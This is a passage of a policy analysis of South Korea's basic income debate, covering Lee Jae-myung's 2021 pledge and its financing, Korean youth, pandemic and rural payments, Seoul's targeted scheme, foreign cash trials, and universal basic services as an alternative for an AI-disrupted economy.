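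The argument applies better to a corner shop than to the companies at the centre of Korea's AI boom. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix sell memory chips to data centres abroad, and they have made record profits without relying on Korean shoppers. A basic income funded by taxes also transfers spending power from one group to another, so it raises consumption only to the extent that the people who receive it spend more of each won than the people who pay for it. That is likely when the money goes from rich to poor, but a targeted payment would raise consumption more efficiently.

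### The 2021 pledge

Lee announced his most detailed plan for a universal payment on 22 July 2021, when he was governor of Gyeonggi and seeking his party's nomination for president. His statement promises 1 million won a year to every citizen and another 1 million to people aged 19 to 29, who would receive 22 million won over 11 years. The English headline of the report that carries his full statement mistakenly gives the amounts as 100,000 won a year for everyone and 200,000 for young people. These are a tenth of the correct figures, since the 22 million total requires 2 million a year. Moon's *Lee Jae-myung Advances to Presidential Election... 'Basic Income Controversy' Inevitable* gives the right amounts.

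The payments, of 250,000 won each in local currency, would have started in 2023 and increased to at least four a year by the end of the term. Lee's long-term goal was 500,000 won a month, which he described as the amount the state guarantees for living expenses to people on basic livelihood support. He conceded that no government could reach that goal within one term.

Paying 1 million won a year to each of 51 million people costs 51 trillion won a year. The supplement for about 7 million young people adds 7 trillion. Lee planned to find 25 trillion by cutting and reordering existing spending and 25 trillion by phasing out tax exemptions, which were worth about 60 trillion a year. Phasing out exemptions raises taxes on the people and companies that lose them. New taxes on land and carbon would cover the rest and allow the payment to grow.

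Lee estimated that a 1% land tax would raise about 50 trillion won, which he proposed to share equally among all citizens, at roughly 980,000 won each. A person would pay more than they received only if they owned land worth more than 98 million won, or 392 million for a family of four. Lee expected 80% to 90% of people to come out ahead, and he hoped that this majority would defend a tax that voters would otherwise resist. The design is clever because the tax funds a payment that makes the tax popular. The gross cost of 51 trillion won greatly overstates how much money would change hands, since most landowners would get back some or all of what they paid.

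Lee was less careful with his carbon tax figures. He estimated that a tax of 50,000 won a tonne would raise 30 trillion won, which implies 600 million tonnes of taxed emissions. At 80,000 won a tonne, the same emissions would raise 48 trillion won, not the 64 trillion he gave for a rate of "80,000 KRW or more". Revenue should also shrink over time if the tax reduces emissions. The revenue can soften the effect of higher energy prices for a couple of decades, but it is a poor way to fund a permanent income.

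In *Lee Jae-myung's Basic Income 'Baekgajaengmyeong'... Can It Succeed Despite Controversy?*, Koo put critics' objections to Lee Han-joo. One was that 1 million won a year, or about 80,000 won a month, is only pocket money. He answered that the payment had to start small for lack of money, that it was a right rather than charity, and that it would make taxpayers trust the state more. This is a fair defence of a first step towards something larger, but it doesn't support the argument about AI, because nobody who loses a salary to a machine can live on 80,000 won a month.

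The objection about targeting came from within Lee's political camp. Koo reported in *Im Jong-seok* that Im, a former chief of staff to President Moon Jae-in, called equal payments regardless of assets or income "neither just nor realistic". For the same 51 trillion won, the state could pay the poorest fifth of the population 5 million won each, or a little over 400,000 a month. Lee's side could reply that new taxes would keep the rich from gaining, since a rich landowner might receive 1 million won but pay 10 million in land tax. In its first years, however, the plan relied mainly on cuts to spending and tax exemptions rather than on new taxes.

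Critics also feared that landlords would pass the land tax on to tenants. Lee Han-joo replied that land makes up a small part of an apartment's value, so the tax would fall mainly on companies and large landowners. A stronger reply would have been that landlords usually charge as much rent as they can already, and a tax on land can't reduce the amount of land. With the same number of flats and tenants, rents shouldn't rise, so most economists expect landowners to bear such a tax. A tax on buildings is different because it discourages construction and makes housing scarcer.

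Lee's answer on wages was less convincing. He responded to the worry that employers would use the payment as an excuse to pay less by saying that employers would receive it too. But an employer's own 1 million won doesn't affect what the company offers its staff. He could have said that workers with another source of income can turn down bad offers, which should push wages up. The downward and upward effects on wages would both be small at 80,000 won a month, but could matter at 500,000.

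### The cost of a payment that replaces wages

The target of 500,000 won a month would cost 306 trillion won a year. Prices have risen since 2021, and 600,000 won a month would cost about 367 trillion. By comparison, the public finance economist Oh Jong-hyeon (2026) writes in *초과세수, 지금의 선택은 어떤 청구서로 돌아올까* that the government first budgeted 390.2 trillion won in national tax revenue for 2026, then raised its estimate to 415.4 trillion in March because of the chip boom. The government's 2026 budget proposal set total spending at about 728 trillion won, including pensions and other funds with their own contributions. In a speech published by Asia Economy as *[Full Text] President Lee* (2025), Lee presented that budget as the country's first for the AI era, with 10 trillion won for AI.

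| Payment to each of 51 million people | Yearly cost | Share of 2026 national tax revenue | Share of proposed 2026 spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 won a year | 13 trillion won | 3% | 2% |
| 1 million won a year | 51 trillion won | 12% | 7% |
| 300,000 won a month | 184 trillion won | 44% | 25% |
| 500,000 won a month | 306 trillion won | 74% | 42% |
| 600,000 won a month | 367 trillion won | 88% | 50% |

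Korea could afford a basic income of 1 million won per person a year if voters wanted it enough, though it would cost about five times what the government planned to spend on AI. Paying 600,000 won a month would take nearly nine-tenths of all national taxes and leave little for schools, defence or anything else. The net cost would be lower than the table shows, because a basic income would replace some existing benefits and many people would pay their share back in tax. One proposal in the study by Kang and colleagues starts at 300,000 won a month and folds child allowances and wage subsidies for low earners into the payment. But the state would still have to collect the gross amount first, which would require much higher tax rates.

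Lee is counting on AI to enlarge the economy, and Jang's review makes a rough test possible. Economists at Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade. An OECD team put the figure for the United States at between 0.3 and 0.7 points. Daron Acemoglu of MIT expects a total gain of only 0.66% over ten years. Korea produces more than 2,500 trillion won a year, and national taxes take about a sixth of that. If Korea made the same gains, after a decade the state would collect roughly 67 trillion won more a year on the Goldman Sachs forecast, between 12 and 30 trillion on the OECD's, and less than 3 trillion on Acemoglu's. The extra revenue on the Goldman Sachs forecast would pay for a basic income of 1 million won a year, but none of the forecasts would produce nearly enough for 600,000 won a month.

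The three do not model the AGI that Hassabis expects by about 2030. If machines could do almost all human work, output might grow far beyond any of these figures, making a generous basic income affordable. The need for a basic income and the money to fund it would then arrive together, which makes Lee's argument more coherent than the present budget suggests. The risk is an intermediate stage in which AI could replace a call-centre worker without being much more productive, leaving the state with more people to support but not much more money.

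A basic income needs tax revenue that is steady as well as large. Sung Tae-yoon, an economist at Yonsei University, told Moon in 2021 that it needs money every year and that special taxes are unlikely to provide it unless the state owns something like oil. By Oh's figures, corporate tax revenue rose from 55.5 trillion won in 2020 to 103.6 trillion in 2022, fell to 62.5 trillion in 2024 and recovered to 84.6 trillion in 2025. The extra 25.2 trillion won that the government expected in March 2026 would fund a single payment of just under 500,000 won per person. Oh warns that if the government commits a temporary windfall to permanent spending, it will still have to fund that spending after the boom ends.

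Lee has been more careful as president than he was as a candidate. At a press conference on 8 June 2026, two days before The Economist published its interview, he said the government would put excess tax revenue into long-term investment to restore the economy's potential for growth, 이데일리 reported. He also warned that hasty schemes for sharing excess profits could make companies less competitive while their industry was still growing, according to 정 (2026) in *초과이윤 논쟁 신중…국제적 논의 필요*. Acting too early "could mean trampling on new shoots", he said, in the translation printed in Herald Business' *Lee says odds of his own imprisonment or impeachment are 'pretty high'*. But the government had not dropped the idea of linking wealth from AI to basic income. Later that month his prime minister, Kim Min-seok, told a World Economic Forum meeting in China that he was considering how to do so, according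 to Financial News' *Prime Minister Kim Says He Is Considering Linking AI-Generated Wealth* (2026).

Lee also warned that day that Korea's companies might all leave if it went first on basic income on its own, Pressian reported. He said some people in Silicon Valley favour the idea, and he wanted an international discussion. His worry is reasonable for taxes on profits, because a chipmaker can build its next factory in Texas. It doesn't apply to the land tax from his 2021 pledge, because a company can't move its land abroad.

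## What cash payments in Korea have shown

Korean governments have made payments called basic income, or something close to it, for ten years, and Lee started most of them. None has had all five features of a basic income: cash, regular, individual, universal and unconditional. Few were set up as experiments, so they are better evidence of how such payments run in practice than of what the money does for people.

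### The youth and pandemic payments

In 2016, as mayor of Seongnam, Lee began paying every 24-year-old in the city, employed or not, 250,000 won a quarter for a year. He called it a "youth dividend". He chose 24 because people finish university at about that age and he wanted to support those who could not find work, according to the NLI Research Institute's *コロナで拡大した格差をどう解消する？* (2021), a Japanese comparison of Korean politicians' relief plans. In 2019, as governor of Gyeonggi, he extended the payment to the whole province.

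Both programs made individual, unconditional payments, but only to people of a single age. Each person received four payments, so the income was regular in a limited sense and could not have let anyone turn down a bad job for long.

The payments have also depended on local politics. *Gyeonggi Youth Basic Income* (Choi, 2026) reports that the province is short of money and will cut its share of the cost from 70% to 30% in 2027, leaving the cities and counties to pay the rest. Of the 31 municipalities, 25 plan to take part, two are undecided and four have refused, including Seongnam, which had already abolished its ordinance. About 111,800 people should qualify, at a total cost of roughly 112 billion won. (The English version of the report puts the province's share this year at 783 billion won, evidently a slip for 78.3 billion.) Young people in Seongnam, where the scheme began, now get nothing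 from it, which fits poorly with the description of basic income as a right by Lee's side.

Unlike the youth payments, the pandemic payments were universal but not regular. In May 2020 Lee gave everyone living in Gyeonggi, including foreigners, 100,000 won in local currency. He announced a second round in 2021 with a budget of 1.35 trillion won, enough to pay the same sum to 13.5 million people.

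Lee prefers local currency because people can spend it only in the area, which helps small shops. In *South Korea's UBI President is a Green Light*, an article for a Canadian group that campaigns for basic income, Yang (2025) says revenue rose by 45% at businesses that accepted Gyeonggi's currency, but gives no source and no comparison with other businesses. Even if the number is right, some of the gain must have been money that customers would otherwise have spent at other shops, such as large supermarkets.

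The evidence is better for the 2020 national relief payment, which went to households. The Korea Development Institute, a state research body, estimated that between 26% and 36% of it became additional spending. Households saved the rest, used it to pay off debts, or spent it on things they would have bought anyway. People had fewer ways to spend money during the pandemic, so a similar payment might increase spending more in normal times. Still, the estimate is a reason for caution about Lee's argument that basic income keeps up demand.

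### The rural basic income

The government's rural pilot comes closest to a basic income. Each resident of selected counties gets 150,000 won a month, regardless of age, income or work. They must be registered in the county and have lived there for at least 30 days. A family of four receives 7.2 million won a year.

| Scheme | Cash | Regular | Individual | Universal | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
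| Seongnam youth dividend, 2016 | No, local currency | Quarterly, for one year | Yes | Only 24-year-olds in the city | Yes |
| Gyeonggi youth basic income, 2019 | No, local currency | Quarterly, for one year | Yes | Only 24-year-olds in the province | Yes |
| Gyeonggi pandemic payments, 2020 and 2021 | No, local currency | No | Yes | Everyone in the province | Yes |
| Rural basic income, 2026 | No, vouchers | Monthly, until the end of 2027 | Yes | Everyone in the chosen counties | Yes, apart from residence |

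The vouchers come on a card or a phone and work only at local businesses that have signed up. This hardly matters in a city, where people can use vouchers for groceries and keep their cash for rent, but it matters more in a village with one shop. Yeongdong, a county that joins in January 2027, plans to map where its residents spend money and fill the gaps in its townships, according to iNews24's *영동·괴산·단양군민 농어촌 기본소득 받는다* (2026).

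The pilot began with ten counties, including Okcheon in the centre of the country and Namhae on the south coast. In June 2026 the agriculture ministry added seven more: Hwacheon, Boeun, Jinan, Muju, Gurye, Boseong and Cheongsong. Their payments began in August. *화천·보은·진안·무주·구례·보성·청송 살면 月15만원 받는다* (최, 2026) puts the cost for all 17 in 2026 at 760.9 billion won. The national government pays 40%, and the province and the county pay 30% each.

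The provinces are the weak point in this arrangement because a county pays only for its own residents, while a province has to contribute for every county that joins. The agriculture minister, Song Mi-ryeong, said in May that even three or four counties could be too many for a province. Nine more counties in South Gyeongsang have since asked to join for 2027, but the province recommended only one, Sancheong, because the provincial share for all nine would have exceeded 190 billion won a year, according to *농어촌 기본소득 19개군 새로 참여…경남은 산청 1곳 선정* (김, 2026).

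Some counties fund payments with their own revenue, which comes from wind power in Yeongyang and solar power in Sinan. Others pay more than the national rate. *Monthly basic income of 200,000 won circulates within community in Gurye experiment* (Kim, 2026) describes a county that pays a third more.

### Whether Okcheon's population recovered

On 10 June 2026 Lee shared on X a news report that Okcheon's population had stopped falling and begun to rise since the payments started. If a two-year scheme could do this much, he asked, wouldn't a permanent and larger one do far more? *Lee calls for permanent rural basic income expansion* (Seo, 2026) gives his post at length. According to the ministry, the population of the first ten counties had grown by 4.7% since the pilot began.

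A rise of that size is very unlikely to be chance. The 69 counties that the state classes as losing population shrank by 11.2% over the past decade, a little over 1% a year. Nothing else that happened to these ten counties in 2026 would explain why they grew by several per cent. The payment almost certainly raised the number of registered residents, but Lee needs the stronger claim that it can keep the countryside from emptying.

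Okcheon's new residents may have come from nearby counties. Of North Chungcheong's five shrinking counties, only Okcheon was in the scheme when Lee wrote his post, so a family of four in neighbouring Boeun could gain 600,000 won a month by moving there. Such moves would shift population from Boeun to Okcheon without benefiting rural Korea as a whole. Neither Lee's post nor the ministry's total shows how many arrivals came from nearby counties and how many from Seoul.

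The scheme's expansion will provide a rough test of where Okcheon's new residents came from. Boeun joined in August, and the other three counties, Yeongdong, Goesan and Danyang, join in January. If the payment mostly drew people from neighbouring counties, Okcheon's growth should stop or reverse once those counties pay too. If it drew them from cities, all five could grow. The top-ups complicate this a little, because Goesan will pay 200,000 won a month, Danyang 170,000 and Yeongdong 160,000, so people could still gain by moving between them.

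Others may have changed their registration without moving. Okcheon borders Daejeon, a city of about 1.4 million people, and someone who works in the city could register at a parent's house in the county. The 30-day residence rule forbids this, but officials can't easily check where somebody sleeps. The vouchers discourage it, since someone living as far away as Seoul would have trouble spending them, but someone in Daejeon could drive over on Saturdays. School enrolment and household electricity use would show much better than the register whether people have moved in.

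It is also hard to say what would have happened without the payment. The ministry chose counties partly for their commitment to the project, so they may be better run than those it turned down. In the spring, 44 counties applied and the ministry took seven. In November, 34 of the 52 counties not yet in the project applied, according to 이데일리's *'월 15만원' 농어촌 기본소득에 34개군 신청…19일 잠정 발표 예정* (2026), and the ministry took 19. Drawing lots among the applicants would have avoided this problem at no cost and created a randomised trial of a payment to whole communities, which very few countries have run. The rejected applicants are still the best comparison group available, since they at least wanted to join.

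The ministry also reports that the number of businesses accepting the vouchers rose by 13.7%. This is weak evidence of a livelier economy, because the number also rises when existing shops sign up.

The payment is an expensive way to attract residents. The 2026 budget for the first ten counties is 584.3 billion won, enough for about 325,000 people, so a 4.7% rise in population means roughly 15,000 newcomers. That is nearly 40 million won a year per newcomer, even if all of them really moved. But most of the money goes to people who already lived there. Whether it is well spent depends mainly on what it does for them, which the population figures Lee cites don't measure.

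### The case for a permanent payment

Lee makes a good point about permanence. Few people would sell a flat in Seoul and move to a village for a payment that ends in December 2027, so a temporary scheme probably attracts fewer committed settlers than a permanent one. He also expects a permanent payment to revive local shops, ease house prices around Seoul and give residents a comfortable old age. The effect on Seoul would be tiny. All 69 counties together have fewer than three million people, so even if their population rose by 5%, with all the newcomers coming from the capital region, only about 140,000 of that region's roughly 26 million people would leave.

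He calls the cost a matter of priorities. He wrote that county governments already spend more than 20 million won per resident a year, and that the rural payment totals 1.8 million won, about 9% of that. The National Assembly estimates that paying it in all 69 counties would cost 4.9 trillion won a year.

Lee proposes to use the special tax for rural areas, which raised 7 trillion won in 2024 and 9.2 trillion in 2025, and is forecast to raise 13.6 trillion in 2026. About half of the 2024 revenue came from a levy on share sales, so revenue rises and falls with the stock market. Spending 4.9 trillion won would take a little over a third of the 2026 revenue, but would have taken 70% in 2024. A permanent payment would thus depend on share sales, and in a bad year the government would have to cut it or find the money elsewhere. Lee would take the money from rural roads and bridges. Some of those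 projects may be wasteful, but it isn't clear that villagers would be better off with vouchers if their roads were failing.

The government is expanding the rural payment before it knows the results. In September the cabinet approved a budget bill with 1.1658 trillion won for the payment in 2027, five times the original 2026 budget. 김 (2026), in *농어촌 기본소득 지역 2배 확대…프리랜서도 육아수당 150만원*, reports that the national share will rise from 40% to 50%. Provinces and counties will pay a smaller share, but their combined cost will rise from about 457 billion won to roughly 1.17 trillion.

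In November an analysis warned that enlarging the scheme before the evaluation ends would make its effects harder to verify (김, *농촌 기본소득 1.2조 확대에 재정부담 우려…정부 "지방재정 여건 고려*, 2026). The warning is sound. Each county that joins leaves one fewer for comparison, and voters rarely let a government withdraw a payment from half of the country's shrinking counties because of a disappointing study. A week later the new prime minister, Han Seong-sook, said the amount should grow much more (이데일리, *한 총리 "농어촌 기본소득 내년 1.1조원이지만…더 많이 늘려야*, 2026).

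The National Assembly passed an 825 trillion won budget for 2027 on 2 December (이, 2026, *825조 규모 내년도 예산안, 국회 본회의 통과…역대 최대 순증*). The next day the ministry named the 19 new counties, which will bring the total to 36. The rural payment is still a very small part of public spending. Oh Geon-ho, who co-leads a group that campaigns for a stronger welfare state, complained in September that the government had "mega projects" for growth but none for the safety net, even though tax revenue was plentiful.

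### Seoul's targeted alternative

Seoul tried a different design under its conservative mayor, Oh Se-hoon. The city launched Safety Income in July 2022 and renamed it Stepping Stone Income in 2024. A household qualified if its income was at most 85% of the national median and its assets were at most 326 million won. Each month, the city paid half the gap between the household's income and the income threshold (Park 2026, *Seoul's income trial offers dignity, choice*). This is a negative income tax with an asset test. It is regular and has no work requirement, but it is neither universal nor paid to individuals.

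At Seoul's forum in December 2022, city council chair Kim Hyeon-gi described Guryong, a shanty town of about 1,100 households in his district. He said that only a fifth of them received the state's basic livelihood support, according to the transcript of 서울시's *2022 서울 국제 안심소득 포럼* (2022). Lee would use the same households to argue for basic income. Another speaker at the forum, Suh Sang-mok of the Korea National Council on Social Welfare, objected that paying everyone would cost far too much.

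Seoul's scheme had two advantages over Lee's. It paid in cash, and it followed a control group of similar households that did not get the money. Abigail Davis, a British researcher who advises looking beyond jobs and earnings when judging results, told Park that cash gives people dignity and choice in a way that vouchers do not. In October 2024 the city announced that earnings had risen in 31.1% of the supported households. That alone is weak evidence that the payments worked, because in any group of poor families some will earn more after a year or two when someone finds a job or recovers from an illness. The figure that matters in the debate with Lee is the scheme's effect, which the city has to measure by subtracting the change in the control group.

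Safety Income would be much cheaper than a universal payment and would do more for the poorest, but it is less suited to the job losses Lee expects. Young people have so far been the most affected by AI, but because the city assesses the whole household, a graduate who can't find a first job and lives with working parents would usually get nothing. The asset limit is also well below the price of an average flat in Seoul, so it would exclude a laid-off office worker of 50 who owns one. A government could loosen both rules, but that would bring the cost closer to that of a basic income.

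### Participation income

By 10 April 2026, more than two weeks before Lee put his question to Hassabis, Lee's health and welfare ministry had set up a task force with a team for planning basic income. The Asia Business Daily's *Government Launches Institutionalization of Lee Jae-myung's 'Basic Income'* describes the team as the first of its kind in a central ministry. The ministry wants to start a pilot in 2027 but prefers a participation income, which people receive for doing something socially useful. The pilot would cover young and middle-aged adults, because children already have an allowance and older people have a basic pension.

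The ministry gives almost the same reasons as Lee for a new payment, but it proposes to attach a condition so that people do not lose the will to work and society gets something in return.

A payment with conditions answers only part of Lee's argument. It would reach graduates who have never had a job and so cannot claim unemployment benefit. It could also give them a useful role, which might help them more than money. An official said that educated young people were anxious because they found "nothing to do" after leaving education, a problem that cash doesn't solve. Hassabis similarly worries about where people will find purpose.

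But the participation income would bring back two problems that were an important reason for dropping conditions: officials make mistakes, and people in trouble fail to apply. Somebody would have to decide whether visiting a lonely neighbour counts, how many hours are enough and who checks. A person with severe depression may need the money most but struggle to take part. If the ministry required 20 hours a week, the scheme would be much like a low-paid public job. If it accepted almost anything, the condition would mainly reassure taxpayers. This looser version would be closer to basic income and would probably work better for Lee's purposes.

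The ministry has no clear source of funds. One official suggested that if young people's activities reduced traffic accidents, the savings, such as lower insurance premiums, could help pay for the scheme. But drivers and insurers would receive those savings, so the state would have to tax them to get the money. It would also have to prove that the volunteers had prevented the accidents.

### Randomised trials abroad

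The best evidence on whether people stop working comes from trials that assigned recipients at random. Finland ran one in 2017 and 2018 with 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58, and compared them with about 173,000 others on unemployment benefit. Recipients didn't have to look for work, and they kept the payment if they found it. The government hoped this would encourage them to take jobs. Heikki Hiilamo, a Finnish professor of social policy, told the Seoul forum that both groups worked about 50 days on average in the first year.

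In the second year, recipients worked six days more than the control group, but the government had also introduced new penalties for unemployed people, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the payment. Recipients also reported less stress and more confidence in the future, though this result is less reliable because few people in the control group answered the survey. Hiilamo suggested a participation income as a possible next step, and the Korean ministry has since taken up the same idea.

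OpenResearch, an American non-profit that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped fund, tested a much larger sum. Starting in 2020, it paid 1,000 dollars a month for three years to 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois. A control group of 2,000 received 50 dollars a month. The participants were aged 21 to 40 when they joined, and their households earned about 30,000 dollars a year on average, so the 1,000-dollar payment raised household income by around 40%.

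Eva Vivalt and colleagues found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) that recipients were two percentage points less likely to have a job than the control group and worked about 1.3 hours a week less. Their income apart from the payment was about $1,500 a year lower. They used much of the extra time for leisure and did not, on average, find better jobs. This counts against the hope that a basic income lets people hold out for better work.

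Recipients spent about 310 dollars a month more than the control group, with the largest increases on food, rent and transport. They also gave more money to other people. They showed no sign of the waste that opponents often predict. Stress fell and mental health improved in the first year, but both effects had faded by the second.

A loss of 1.3 hours a week is about eight working days a year, which is modest for a payment of this size. But if people across the whole country worked that much less, tax revenue would fall just as the state needed more of it.

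This reduction in work would matter much less in the economy that Lee describes. Output is lost when people work fewer hours and employers are short of staff. But if there are more people than jobs, somebody else can take those hours, so a payment that persuades a parent to work part-time may help a neighbour into a job. The American trial ran mostly while employers were struggling to find workers, so it provides little evidence about a basic income in the conditions for which Lee wants one.

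No trial tests a permanent national payment in an economy short of jobs. People in a three-year trial know they will need a job when it ends, so they have good reason not to quit. A thousand recipients spread across two states are too few to change rents or what employers must offer workers. Recipients also don't pay for the trial, whereas a country would have to tax its own people to fund a national payment. Alaska's yearly dividend has lasted for decades, but it is too small to live on.

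Korea's rural scheme pays everyone in a county, so it can show how shops and rents respond, which most trials can't. If Lee makes it permanent, it will also show what people do with an income they expect to keep. But almost 40% of the people in these counties are elderly, and young workers are scarce, so the results are a poor guide to what would happen in a city where AI has replaced office workers.

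## Housing, education, transport and health care as public services

People can spend a basic income on whatever they choose, but they can't exchange the services that Hassabis suggested for something else. A tenant can spend 300,000 won on rent, a dentist or a concert, but can use a free bus pass only for bus journeys.

*The Case for Universal Basic Services* (Gough, 2020) bases its definition of basic services on needs that all people share, such as health and shelter, and that cause serious harm when unmet. The state guarantees everyone in the country enough of each service to meet the need, which may be less than people want. Governments disagree about whether "everyone" includes residents who are not citizens. The service can be free, like a state school, or cheap enough for anyone to afford.

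In Gough's account, the state has to give people a right to the service, fund it and regulate the providers, but it doesn't have to run the service itself. A city can own its buses or pay a private company to run them, and either arrangement counts as a basic service if everyone can get to a clinic.

"Universal" also means less for public services than it does for basic income. Everybody would receive a basic income every month, whereas a universal service gives everyone the right to use it when they need it. Only sick people receive treatment, and a childless adult gets no direct use out of a primary school.

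### The London proposal of 2017

The term "universal basic services" comes from the Institute for Global Prosperity at University College London, which chose it to invite comparison with universal basic income. *Social prosperity for the future* (Portes, Reed and Percy, 2017) listed seven services: health care, education, legal services and democracy, shelter, food, transport and information. Britain already provided the first three, and the paper estimated that the other four would cost £42.16 billion a year, or 2.3% of GDP.

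| Service | What people would get | Yearly cost | Weekly value to a user | Same money as weekly cash for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter | 1.5 million new social homes, rent-free | £13.0 billion | £86.87 | £3.85 |
| Food | 1.8 billion meals for households that run short | £4.0 billion | £12.96 | £1.19 |
| Transport | Free local buses | £5.2 billion | £21.20 | £1.54 |
| Information | Basic phone, home internet, television licence | £19.9 billion | £5.43 | £5.88 |
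| All four | | £42.16 billion | £126.46 | £12.47 |

On these figures, services look ten times better than cash. Most of the difference comes from housing, because few people would get a home. The 1.5 million new homes would house about one British household in 18, while the cash column shows the same £13 billion divided among the whole population. If the state gave that money as cash to only 1.5 million households, each would receive £167 a week. The table therefore mostly compares help for a few with help for everyone, and is of little use in deciding whether the help should come as a service or as cash.

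The information service would cost nearly half the total, yet each user would gain £5.43 a week from it, less than the £5.88 everyone could have in cash. This contradicts the claim by Portes and colleagues that services always deliver more value than cash for the same spending. They also put the average gain for the poorest tenth at £83.23 a week, although their figures for the four services add up to £72.23.

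The plan would be funded by lowering the income at which people start to pay income tax from £11,500 a year to £4,300. An average taxpayer in the top 60% of the population would pay about £41 more a week and receive services worth about £20. That is a reasonable price for a better safety net, but voters would notice it.

Gough's later costing includes the investment that the 2017 bus figure left out. Free travel doesn't help people who live where no bus runs, so the state would first have to buy buses and open routes. He puts the running cost at 0.26% of GDP, close to the 2017 figure, and investment at a further 0.63%. His longer list of services includes energy, water, banking and social care, none of which has its own heading in the 2017 list. He cites an estimate of about £6 billion a year for a comprehensive care system, which is roughly 0.3% of British GDP, though the article misprints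 it as 3%.

Supporters of the plan often compare its £42 billion cost with that of a basic income. Paying everyone £73.10 a week, then the rate of British unemployment benefit, would have cost nearly £250 billion a year, which Moore, in *Forget a basic income*, calls an extremely expensive way to meet core needs. But a basic income would give every person an income, and the state could recover much of the money through tax, whereas the plan would give most people a bus pass and an internet connection.

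Portes and colleagues described public services and basic income as complementary, and costed an optional basic income of £20 a week on top of the services. It would replace child benefit and part of some other payments, and would cost £44.5 billion, slightly more than the four services together.

### Services against cash

The case for services is clearest in health care, because illness is expensive and hard to predict. Suppose one person in a hundred needs treatment costing 30 million won this year. The state can pay for the treatment or spend the same money giving everyone 300,000 won. If it gives cash, 99 people have a little extra and the sick person can't afford the hospital. People could use the cash to buy insurance, but private insurers make more money if they turn away the sick or charge them more. A government can forbid this and require everyone to be insured, but it will then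 have created most of a public health service.

A second argument is that a single large provider is often cheaper. Gough notes that one railway or water network can serve a city at a lower cost than several, and that an unregulated private owner could then overcharge. This is a good argument for public control of networks but a much weaker one for public provision of food, because shops already compete and a state canteen has no obvious advantage over them.

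Gough also argues that services reduce inequality. In 27 mostly rich countries in the late 2000s, public services were worth 76% of the disposable income of the poorest fifth of people and 14% of that of the richest fifth. But an equal cash payment would also be a far larger share of a small income than of a large one. Much of the spending also goes on health care, and an operation doesn't make a patient richer than a healthy neighbour. The figures are a strong reason not to cut services to fund a basic income, but they don't show that South Korea should spend additional money on services rather than cash.

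The best argument for cash is that people know their own circumstances. A mother whose own parents look after her child gets nothing from a free nursery place and can't use it to pay the rent. Gough replies that citizens' assemblies, advised by experts, could decide which services people need. An assembly may well choose sensible services for a whole city, but it can't know each family's circumstances. The case for choice is weaker when other people bear the consequences. A parent who spends money meant for schooling on something else harms the child, and someone who skips a vaccination may infect the neighbours.

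Cash suits unusual tastes but deals badly with expensive needs, although its supporters often say that it suits unusual needs. A basic income gives a wheelchair user the same sum as everyone else, while a care service can provide more help to those who need more. Portes and colleagues note that basic income does not directly address disability or housing costs, which they call the most expensive and problematic parts of British welfare.

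Cash is easier to administer than services, since the state needs little more than a register of residents and their bank details. For a care service, somebody has to decide how many hours of help each person gets. Schools and buses avoid most of these decisions because anyone can use them without a means test, but public housing has to be allocated because there are never enough cheap flats for everyone who wants one.

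### A tenant in Seoul

Housing is also where cash is most likely to end up with someone other than the recipient. Suppose a tenant in Seoul earns 3 million won a month after tax and pays 900,000 won in rent. The state offers either 300,000 won a month in cash or a similar public flat for 600,000 won a month. If nobody else gets the offer, the tenant has 2.4 million won left after rent either way. The cash is slightly better, because the tenant could move in with a friend, or to a cheaper city, and keep it.

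Now suppose that every tenant in the city is in the same position and gets the same offer. Each spends 30% of their income on rent, and nobody can build more flats. The cash raises each tenant's income to 3.3 million won, so they are willing to pay 990,000 won in rent. They bid against each other for the same flats until rents reach that level. Each tenant keeps 210,000 won of the payment and the landlord gets the other 90,000.

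The state sets the rent for a public flat, so the tenant keeps the full 300,000 won. But at 600,000 won, more people want a flat than before, including young adults who live with their parents and commuters from outside the city. Since the number of flats hasn't grown, they have to wait.

If builders can add flats at today's costs, higher rents encourage them to build. Rents then fall back towards 900,000 won as the new flats fill up, and the tenant with cash keeps nearly all of it. The state can also build, which shortens the queue for public flats.

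| | Every tenant gets 300,000 won | Every tenant gets a public flat at 600,000 won |
|---|---|---|
| Number of flats is fixed | Rent rises to 990,000 won; tenant gains 210,000 | Tenant gains 300,000 won; newcomers wait |
| Number of flats can grow | Rent returns to about 900,000 won; tenant gains nearly 300,000 | Tenant gains 300,000 won; the queue shortens if the state builds |

Seoul is somewhere in between. Developers can replace low blocks with towers, but this takes years, and land near the centre is scarce. A large cash payment would therefore probably raise rents at first, though by much less than the payment. A land tax like the one Lee proposed in 2021 would recover some of the landlords' gain.

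The example overstates the case for public housing by assuming that the state already owns a flat for every tenant. The state would have to buy or build those flats, and most tenants would get nothing until it did. For Seoul, building new homes matters more than the choice between cash and cheap rent.

### What Korea already provides

Korea already has extensive basic services in all four fields that Hassabis named. Primary and middle school are compulsory and free, and high school has been free since 2021. The main gap is private tutoring, on which families spent about 29 trillion won in 2024. More public schooling would not easily close this gap, because parents pay tutors to put their children ahead of others competing for university places. If the state gave every child the same extra lesson, the children's ranking would stay the same and parents would still have a reason to pay for another.

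National health insurance has covered nearly everyone since 1989, and most of the hospitals it pays are private. It covers roughly two-thirds of patients' medical costs, so people who are seriously ill still face large bills. Rural areas are also short of emergency and maternity care. In May 2025 Lee promised stronger public and regional health care and a larger pilot of sickness benefits for people too ill to work, according to Asia Economy. Health services alone can't fully support those people, because free treatment doesn't replace lost wages.

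Cities have cheap subways and buses, older people ride the subway free, and a national pass refunds part of regular passengers' fares. But buses are rare in the countryside. Lee promised more passes for the cities and on-demand buses for rural areas, which is sensible because fare discounts don't help people in villages that have no bus service.

Housing has the largest gap. Less than a tenth of homes are public rentals, and the shortage is worst around Seoul, where the jobs are. Poor tenants can get help with rent, but only after a means test. Yet Lee made one of his vaguest campaign promises on housing, saying he would supply a wide range of homes "centered on the needs of consumers".

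### Lee's basic society

Lee was talking about basic services more than three years before Hassabis recommended them to him. As leader of the Democratic Party, he presented the idea of a "basic society" in January 2023 and became chairman of a party committee on it in February. Oh reports in *Anchored Lee Jae-myung's 'Basic Society'* that Lee told the committee's first meeting the state should begin with income, housing and finance, and then guarantee other parts of life "under the concept of 'basic services'". He based this on economic rights in the constitution.

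In the 2025 campaign, Lee promised a national committee to run the programme. It combined cash payments, such as wider child allowances and the rural basic income, with services ranging from after-school care to nursing.

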